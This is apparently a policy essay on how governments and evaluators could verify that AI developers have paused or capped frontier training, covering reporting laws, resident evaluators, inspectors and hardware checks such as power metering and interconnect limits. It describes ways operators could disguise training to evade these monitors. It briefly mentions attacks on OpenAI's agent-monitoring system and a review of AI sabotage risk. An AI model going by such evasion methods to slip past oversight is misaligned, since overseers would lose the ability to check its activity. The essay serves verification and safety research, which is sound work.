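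A state's intelligence services can make up for some of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that need no permission from the other side, including satellites, customs data, financial intelligence, informants and grid data obtained by espionage. An intercepted message could reveal when a run will start, which a photograph cannot. Such material may be slow to have any effect, as the stolen British report on the uranium bomb was in Moscow. A government may also be reluctant to reveal what it knows in case it exposes its source, and so have trouble persuading allies or its own companies that the rival has stopped.

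Some of the tools that companies can use on each other are unavailable when the rival is a foreign state. A drone can inspect a Texas data centre for $1,000, but a foreign state can refuse access to its airspace, and its utilities won't hand over meter readings. The state can also hide a site. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, pumping the waste heat into a large body of water, or placing the data centre inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention.

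Large data centres are harder to hide than small ones, which limits how much computing power a state can conceal at one site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the test did not include deliberately concealed sites, and a state might link several small sites, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings.

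It is unclear how much governments know. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the United States secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing capacity, but argues that Washington can't know how China uses it without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers. Purpose is the hardest thing to establish, even when the site is known. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, not training. American satellites could follow the construction and count the cooling units, but the information about inference comes from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and DeepSeek could use the chips for training instead without altering the building.

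## What legal reports, filings and resident evaluators reveal

DeepSeek's engineers will know what its chips are doing, which a satellite can't show. A government can order companies on its own territory to report some of what their engineers know, and a company can let outsiders in to look for themselves. The reporting laws mostly cover existing models and past accidents, so they reveal little about training that a developer postponed or abandoned. An outsider with access to the company's staff and records could find out much more, though not everyone would believe what they reported.

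### What companies must report

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the American law firm ZwillGen explains. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

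New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states require companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a framework, and to produce a transparency report on each new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for these documents as identical. The laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report a serious incident, and to whom.

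| | Threshold | What sets off a report | Who receives it, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A model passes the threshold, or its developer learns that it will | European Commission, within two weeks | A list of such models, without trade secrets |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A new model's release; a critical safety incident; an assessment of the risks of internal use | The public, by the day of release; the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of an incident and normally every three months on internal use | Frameworks and transparency reports; yearly anonymised summaries of incidents |
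| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | A new model's release; a critical safety incident | The public, before release; a new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of an incident | Frameworks and transparency reports |

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large developers must undergo a yearly independent audit, which no other state had required.

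None of these laws would reliably reveal a run that never started. The EU AI Act comes closest, because a developer that has planned a large enough run already knows that the model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate a model's training compute before pretraining begins. The Commission might therefore receive notice of a model that never appears. But the Act does not clearly require the developer to report a postponement, and it may not cover a model built only for internal research. In California and New York, a company with no new model to release has nothing to report.

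If a company halts a run at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the half-trained model is already large enough to be covered by state law. But the transparency report is due only when the company releases the model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains for New York, and the company may never do so. If staff use the model internally, California's Office of Emergency Services should receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks. That summary is confidential and need not mention that the run stopped early.

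A run that a developer has kept small is just as hard to recognise. At a third of their peak speed, the hundred thousand chips in the earlier calculation for Grok 4 would pass the EU threshold in about three and a half days. Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold. The Commission would therefore expect a notice about almost any frontier run, whether or not the developer had held back. The notice might include an estimate of the run's size, but nobody has to tell the Commission how large a run the developer could have managed.

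### When no report arrives

Suppose California hears nothing from a large developer for nine months. The company may have postponed its next run, or it may have had an incident and illegally failed to report it. It may also be halfway through the largest run in its history, which would be legal. Anthropic's securities filing disclosed a delay, but no AI law required it to.

California's SB 53 gives companies some reason not to invent a pause. It forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover a fictitious safety pause. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 has Anthropic spending that much on compute and infrastructure about every 15 minutes. A promise to pause may also not be in the document the law requires. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework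 for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy.

The United States briefly had a broader reporting requirement. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and about very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never completed the rule.

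A new law could revive this idea and extend it to cancellations. A developer would file the planned start date of each large run, its approximate size and the chips set aside for it. It would also report any postponement, early halt or reduction within a couple of weeks, and give the reason. Outsiders had no such record for Anthropic's delay from November to January. A regulator could also require a signed statement every quarter that no run above the threshold had begun, so that a company training in secret would have to lie rather than stay silent, as it can now.

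Companies could register training runs they never meant to carry out, then cancel them and take credit for restraint. The regulator could make this harder by asking for evidence that the chips, data and staff were ready. It would still have to sort through many routine changes of plan to find the few that were due to caution.

A reporting rule would also have to specify who sees the reports. If they were confidential, the government would know that a company had slowed down, but competitors who might slow down in response would not. Publishing the reports in full would reveal the company's research schedule to those competitors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish only whether each company had begun a run above the threshold that quarter. This would suit a ban on new pretraining better than a limit on run size, because it wouldn't show how far a run exceeded the threshold.

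### METR's six researchers

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that these evaluators often get limited model access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Even generous access to models would not help much in detecting a pause, because a run that never started produces no model to test.

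An evaluator with access to records and staff can ask why a run did not happen, then check an engineer's answer against a manager's and both against the log of chip activity. METR had some access of this kind for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared the full draft of that assessment with METR as well as the redacted one.

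The current arrangement gives evaluators much more access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (how the networks are built). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when a question of risk depends on it.

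METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, but may not reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

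CNA reports that in negotiating these terms, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators still get less than the employee-like access the companies promised, also because of concern about trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI made a broader promise to the White House at the end of September, which covers outside audits but is voluntary.

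### METR's study of Anthropic's progress

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The project was separate from the six residents' work, and Anthropic had arranged it earlier in the year. The assessment is a good test of how much an evaluator can learn inside a company and then tell the public.

METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, records of how efficient its training methods had become, staff surveys and figures for its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive, according to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

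METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. A year's work in 2026 would then produce as much improvement as about 16 months or three years of work at the earlier rate. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a narrower range (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

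METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that using AI in research had caused about 80% of it, but considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing at the old rate, so the finding about compute doesn't show that Anthropic was training less. Outsiders who estimated training compute from benchmark results would probably have attributed the faster progress to bigger runs. They would also have underestimated the progress, since Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 that left out its newest unreleased models.

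The public can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

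METR could still criticize Anthropic. After reading both the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August, it wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

### Whether an evaluator could confirm a pause

A team like METR's could probably confirm that a company had postponed pretraining. It would need the schedule from before the decision, the messages in which managers discussed it, and a log of the largest jobs on the company's chips. It would not need to know the model's architecture. Confirming that a company had kept a run small would be harder, because the team would also have to judge how large a run the company could have managed.

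Anthropic might well let METR publish a finding that pretraining of the next model had not begun by mid-December, since this would reveal no more than the public version of the November study did. That version gave the months in which three unreleased models had finished training: July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But months are too coarse for checking Anthropic's 14-day rule. Anthropic also treats details of compute and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae, so it might remove the size of the postponed run or the number of chips available for it.

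The terms allow METR to tell the public, but the six residents could not privately reassure a competitor because they work under binding agreements. Even METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic cannot see their work. A single public statement would not provide continuing assurance, just as the audit of Calder did not. METR would have to repeat the statement, perhaps every month, so that people would notice if the statements stopped.

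The end date of 29 October applies to the November study, but Tech Trenches used it to argue that METR had left before the delayed run was due to start. The residents' arrangement had been announced only two weeks before that date, and press reports gave no end date for it. If the residents stayed, they were among the few outsiders who could have known in November whether pretraining had begun.

However, six people may be too few, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its residents to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people reading everything an employee can read would spend most of their time keeping up.

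Anthropic had nearly 900 employees for each resident evaluator. That ratio is a serious problem for evaluators looking for every kind of danger, but it matters less for confirming a halt in pretraining. A frontier run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so the team could start by checking the biggest jobs. The check would still depend on Anthropic's list of jobs being complete.

### Whistleblowers

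Employees who know that a pause is false could expose it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about violations of SB 53 or a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer told to restart a run in secret may not qualify. Restarting the run would not in itself violate SB 53, and the employee might have to argue that the company had lied about its safety measures.

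The chance that somebody reveals a secret run depends on how many people know about it and how willing each is to speak up. If 200 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it within six months, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 18%. A company could reduce the chance further by telling fewer people. Outsiders don't know any of these numbers, so although they can learn a lot from a leak, they can't learn much from the absence of one.

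### American inspectors in China, and Chinese inspectors in America

A rival state has more reasons to doubt an evaluator than the public does. To a Chinese official, METR is an American organisation that Anthropic chose. It belongs to a California cybersecurity task force and to a consortium that the American government's standards agency set up. AI companies give METR free use of their models, though they don't pay it for its work. The official could not examine the evidence removed by Anthropic. METR's report would also cover only one company, while the American government could be training a model elsewhere. American officials would have similar doubts about an evaluator chosen by DeepSeek.

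Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, propose in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that the United States and China each send inspectors to work inside the leading AI companies of both countries. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja argue that this needs no new technology, because most AI companies already record what their staff do and which jobs their chips run.

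Such inspectors could check many kinds of limits. They could look at the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were doing research on their own, or examine training data to see which abilities a company was trying to improve. To cope with the volume of records, they could use AI agents to search for possible violations. They would have to trust those agents, though, and Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors use some of the company's own.

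They would also have to trust the company's records. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from another organisation had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. That system does not track training runs, but the findings suggest that tools a company builds for its own use may not withstand someone determined to get around them.

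The plan would need many more people than Anthropic's arrangement does. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five people working ordinary weeks, so a team of six could cover a single post. Each country would need several posts at every large company and data centre, and the inspectors would have to understand frontier training well enough to recognise a disguised run. People with that knowledge are scarce, and many work for the companies under inspection.

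The most common objection is that the inspectors would steal trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees move between companies and share breakthroughs on internal chat systems, and a determined state can bribe staff or break into networks. On this view, inspection would expose few secrets that would not have leaked without it.

This reply probably understates how much inspections would reveal. An inspector would get complete and current records, whereas a spy usually gets fragments that the spy's own government may distrust, as Beria distrusted the British report on the uranium bomb. The country in the lead would also give away more than it received. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from a friendly American non-profit, so it would resist showing its code to Chinese officials. The reply also gets weaker as security improves, because the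 better a company protects itself from theft, the more it would lose by letting inspectors in.

Even honest inspectors could be a security risk, because other people could steal from them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades to count warheads. Those inspectors did not need to know how the warheads worked, but someone enforcing detailed limits on AI research would have to understand the research. A simpler limit would require less access. Inspectors could use job logs and a few interviews to check that nobody has begun a new pretraining run, but they would have to look at the training itself to check what a company is teaching its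 models through RL.

Inspectors' access can be narrow, as it was under a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and their counterparts lived beside a plant in Utah. They had no right to roam the factories, but they watched the gates and could examine any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors checking for a halt in pretraining might similarly see how many chips were working together on each job, but not the code.

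## Checking that known chips are not running a large training job

Instruments could replace part of the inspectors' work at data centres that a developer has declared. A verifier, meaning anyone who wants to check the developer's claim, could meter the power supply, limit how much data passes between chips, or rerun some of the computation the developer says it did. Most of these methods were only proposals until 2026, when small teams built and tested several of them. The results were mostly good, but the tests used simulations or a few chips at a time, and none involved a frontier training run.

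### How training differs from inference

A large training run uses many copies of the model at once. Each copy processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, a long list of numbers that indicates how its weights should change. The copies then pool their gradients so that they all start the next step with the same weights. Copies that answer customers' questions do not need to communicate with one another.

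*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and a gradient of about 1.3 terabytes. If each training step lasts 10 seconds, each copy of the model has to send and receive roughly 260 gigabytes a second in total. A group of 72 chips running the same model for customers would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, less than 1/100,000 as much.

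The pooling also makes a large run's power use rise and fall in rhythm, because chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of a data centre from earlier research, in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by around 30% during each exchange. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that training on a single chip is easiest to recognise when the chip updates its weights, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip's power dips briefly during the update, probably because it is waiting for data from memory.

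These differences are large, but they are differences of degree. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers, each with two chips, during several kinds of work:

- answering text questions: about 10 kilobytes a second;
- generating images: up to about 700 kilobytes a second;
- training with a published method that exchanges data less often: bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second;
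- ordinary training: 2 to 3 gigabytes a second.

They did not test RL, which is mostly inference, so its traffic probably falls between that of inference and pretraining. Fine-tuning only a small part of a finished model's weights also needs less traffic than pretraining. But some innocent work looks like training. Loading a model onto the chips causes a burst of traffic, and reading a long prompt uses a chip much more heavily than writing the answer does.

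### Recognising training from power and activity

AI chips already report figures such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, over about 117 chip-hours of training, inference and other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. They also disguised some of the training, and accuracy on the most difficult disguises ranged from 43% to 87%.

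The readings are free to collect and reveal neither the model nor its data. But they pass through software that the chips' operator controls, so a verifier has to trust that nobody has altered them. This matters less when a cloud company checks on a customer. For example, SpaceXAI might be able to monitor Anthropic this way at Colossus 1 if SpaceXAI still controls the machines' basic software.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping their own sensor around a chip's power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88%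 under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power at the weight update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%.

A classifier of this kind may fail on a disguise that nobody has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the opposite approach, which is to record the work the operator has declared and raise an alarm at anything else. Over a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to monitor a sample of chips or respond only when many monitors raise alarms together.

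The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the monitor's alarm was on almost all the time the chip was idle, which nobody could overlook. A different flaw in the recordings made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarm. Kimpson recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work known to be training. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all of the known training and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But a monitor that recognises an obvious example of training may miss a less obvious one. The experiment used a single chip and a model thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

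A meter for a whole site would need far less equipment. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that detects the rhythm of training in a site's total power draw and follows that rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. A 1% rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at each site, so they also combined readings over a whole day. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried still left 87% of runs detected within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result. The simulated run used most of its site's power, though detection held up when its share fell to a fifth.

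If real sites behave like the simulated one, power metering is more useful than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024. Kimpson and colleagues could not test this against measurements from a real site, because operators keep them private. Some ordinary equipment draws power in a rhythm similar to that of training, and large batches of inference may too. Operators also sometimes smooth their power draw to protect the grid, so the meter would have to sit between the smoothing equipment and the chips.

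### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

A power meter may show that training is taking place, but not what the company is training or how much it has done already. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme for answering those questions, and most of the later research on verification cites it. (Chinchilla was a language model built by DeepMind.) It would work like this:

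1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, examines them for tampering and collects their fingerprints.
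4. For each fingerprint, the company produces the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript really leads to those weights.
5. The transcript then shows how much computation the run used and whether it kept to the rules.

Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors knew what they were sampling from.

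The number of inspections depends on what share of the company's chips took part in the run. Suppose a company has 1.7 million chips, as OpenAI did by Epoch AI's estimate, and uses 100,000 of them for a month. With a snapshot every ten days on average, each of those chips has a 95% chance of having saved at least one. A chip picked at random from the whole fleet therefore has about a 5.6% chance of holding evidence, and if an inspector examines *n* chips:

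chance of finding evidence = 1 − (1 − 0.056)ⁿ

Inspecting 40 chips is enough for a 90% chance of detection. Catching smaller runs among larger stocks of chips takes many more inspections. Shavit calculated that catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The world now has about twice as many frontier AI chips, but governments might care only about larger runs, which take fewer inspections to catch.

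A snapshot from early in a forbidden run does not prove a violation, because the company could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit, although a verifier could compensate by setting the method's threshold at half the actual limit.

Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. The software cannot easily tell training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme also needs a reliable test for false transcripts, and a way to run it without giving the inspector the company's data and weights.

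### Limits on the links between chips

A verifier could also make large-scale training impractical, rather than try to detect it, by almost cutting off groups of chips from one another. Inference could continue, but the groups could not pool gradients as a large training run requires. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections among themselves and very slow ones to everything else. The company could still train a model inside such a group, but not a frontier model, because 128 chips would need about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed and utilisation assumed in earlier examples.

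Published proposals for the limit range from 100 kilobytes to about 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a default alarm threshold of 1 to 10 megabits a second (about 0.13 to 1.25 megabytes) and a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second. At 1 megabyte a second, sending DeepSeek-R1's gradient once would take more than 15 days instead of a few seconds. Companies could train with less communication, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training roughly a hundredfold, which would stretch a six-month run to about 50 years.

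The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes the lower limit of 100 kilobytes a second for each rack of about 100 chips. This is based on Google's published traffic, which averages around 20 kilobytes a second of incoming text per rack across all of Google's chips. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy group of 72 chips could need 14 times the proposed limit, and generating images took up to seven times the limit in their tests. The lower limit would therefore hold back some honest customers' work, and a verifier would probably have to set different limits for different kinds of service.

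In a demonstration published in July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin installed monitoring software on two servers. The software flagged both ordinary training and training with the method that communicates less, even though that method cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Inference traffic stayed under 1 megabyte a second once the model was loaded, but loading it exceeded the limit. A real system would therefore need an exception for loading, perhaps with a trusted server that checks which model is being loaded.

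Engineers could set up such software in a few weeks, and it would reveal only how much data is moving. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin admit that it is trivially easy to fool, because it runs on the operator's own machines. A verifier who distrusted the operator would want separate, sealed devices on the cables. A cruder option is to replace the fast cables between racks with ordinary ones, which could be done within a year, according to the essay. Inspectors could then check the building by eye, as they watched the gates at Votkinsk, although they would still have to find every cable.

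### Recomputing a sample of the output

Limits on traffic do not show what the traffic contains. If a company says that a server is only running a particular model for customers, a verifier can test this by repeating some of the work. The company declares the model, and devices called network taps copy everything that goes into and out of the server. Later, the verifier picks some of the questions at random, runs them through the declared model on another computer, and compares the answers with the server's. If the answers match, the server was probably doing what the company said.

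The company must not be able to rewrite the record afterwards, and it will not want to hand over all its customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes that the taps compute only hashes of the data. The company keeps the data and produces the parts an auditor asks for, and the auditor uses the hashes to check whether the company has changed those parts.

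Each side may also suspect the computer that repeats the work. Scher and Thiergart wanted a data centre that both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) instead suggests that each side bring a computer it trusts, and that they compare the results. The design places these computers in rooms with no outside connection, to stop the model and the conversations from leaking. But if the security failed, recomputation would expose more than any power meter, because somebody has to load the company's model onto the checking machines.

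Honest answers do not always match when recomputed, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and small differences in rounding can change a word. If a verifier tolerates mismatches in 1% of the traffic, up to 1% of the traffic could be something else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives 1% as the share that current prototypes leave unchecked. With traffic limited to 100 kilobytes a second, that leaves 1 kilobyte a second unchecked, which is far too little for pooling ordinary gradients. However, RL needs much less communication, so the author would want the unchecked share below 0.01% before relying on recomputation alone.

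Newer work may close much of that gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a verifier can reproduce a model's output bit for bit if the company supplies enough information about how it ran the model and avoids certain operations. This worked even when the verifier used a different kind of Nvidia chip. Rounding errors then become evidence of which software and hardware produced an answer. If all of the industry's inference could be reproduced this way, a verifier would not have to tolerate any mismatches, but production systems are more varied than those tested.

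The network taps may take longer to develop than the mathematics. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about how to split the light in optical cables without weakening the signal too much, and how to make enough secure taps in time. It recommends starting with a demonstration on servers that do only inference.

### Wiping memory and accounting for it

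A server that passes all these tests could still have part of another model in its memory. The same essay describes how a verifier might erase it. The verifier sends the chips a short starting number, from which they generate enough random-looking data to fill their memory. The verifier then requests pieces of this data from randomly chosen chips. A chip can respond quickly only if it has stored the data, because generating it again takes too long. Afterwards the company reloads the approved model.

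The test has to account for almost all the memory. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes, so a 1-gigabyte model would fit into about 0.005% of it. The verifier also needs to know about every other place in the machine that can store data. For these reasons the author thinks wiping may be impractical. A wipe also clears only the server, so it doesn't remove weights that the company has saved on disks elsewhere.

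A related test checks whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done. The verifier repeats some of the declared work, measures how much computing time or memory it takes, and compares the total with the site's capacity. The essay describes this as more practical than wiping, but says that nobody had yet demonstrated a robust version. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports experiments that could contribute to such a test. They infer how busy a chip is by timing its response to computing and memory tasks, so the verifier does not have to trust the chip's own readings.

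The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What it could expose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | That nobody has altered them | Little beyond how busy the chip is | Tested on nine kinds of chip; tamper-proof readings do not exist yet |
| Outside power meters | The meter and any reference recordings | When the chips work and on what kind of job; very detailed readings may reveal the model's design | Tested on one chip and in simulations |
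| Snapshots and transcripts | The chipmaker, the built-in software and the count of chips | Data, weights and settings, unless the check keeps them hidden | A design with unsolved problems |
| Limits on links | That the limits cover every cable | The amount of traffic | Removing cables is possible soon; the 2026 software prototype is insecure |
| Recomputing outputs | The taps and the checking computers | The model and customers' conversations | Exact recomputation shown; secure taps unfinished |
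| Wiping memory | A complete list of the machine's memory | Little | Possibly impractical |

### RAND's six layers

Every method in the table has a weakness that a determined operator might find, so researchers generally propose using several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research institute RAND, arranges them in six layers. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, network taps, and outside sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

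The paper requires each layer to confirm on its own that the declared work was what the company said, and that no large amount of computing went undeclared, whether at known sites or on chips the verifier doesn't know of. Outside sensors alone would not achieve this, for example, so the paper combines them with recomputation. The sensors indicate how much work the chips did in total, and recomputation shows how much of it the declared jobs explain. Because each layer covers everything, a verifier with several can lose one and still rely on the others.

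Suppose each of the six layers has an even chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is one in 64. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three human ones, the chance is one in four. The paper calls its layers "largely independent", but some failures could affect more than one. Network taps and outside sensors both need secure computers to analyse what they record, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both. A small, loyal team might defeat both whistleblowing and interviews.

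RAND's researchers found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but most of those answers still need research. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on problems including these:

- checking that a chip's circuits match its published design;
- telling from the data passing between chips that a cluster ran only the job its operator declared;
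- detecting code or data that someone has designed to fool a partial re-run;
- predicting how much power a given job ought to use;
- building tamper-proof enclosures, and secure clusters that rival states would both accept.

The 2026 experiments address parts of this list. Gargiulo and Kulp, Kimpson, and Kimpson and colleagues worked on interpreting power readings, and Cankaya worked on partial re-runs. Nobody has reported connecting the pieces into one working layer at a large site. The paper also calls for pilot projects and for teams that try to break the systems, but most tests so far have used disguises devised by the detector's own developers.

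Experts disagree widely about how long the rest will take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for hardware-based verification between rival states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Much of the research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI and so has reason to hope that verification is possible. Yet MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published in March 2026, says that indirect methods such as power and traffic readings are hard to make robust against a state that is trying to cheat. It describes secure chips and trusted computing centres as more promising. The human layers need much less preparation, and physical access can often replace missing technology, as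 Scher and Thiergart point out.

### A halt, a pause and a cap

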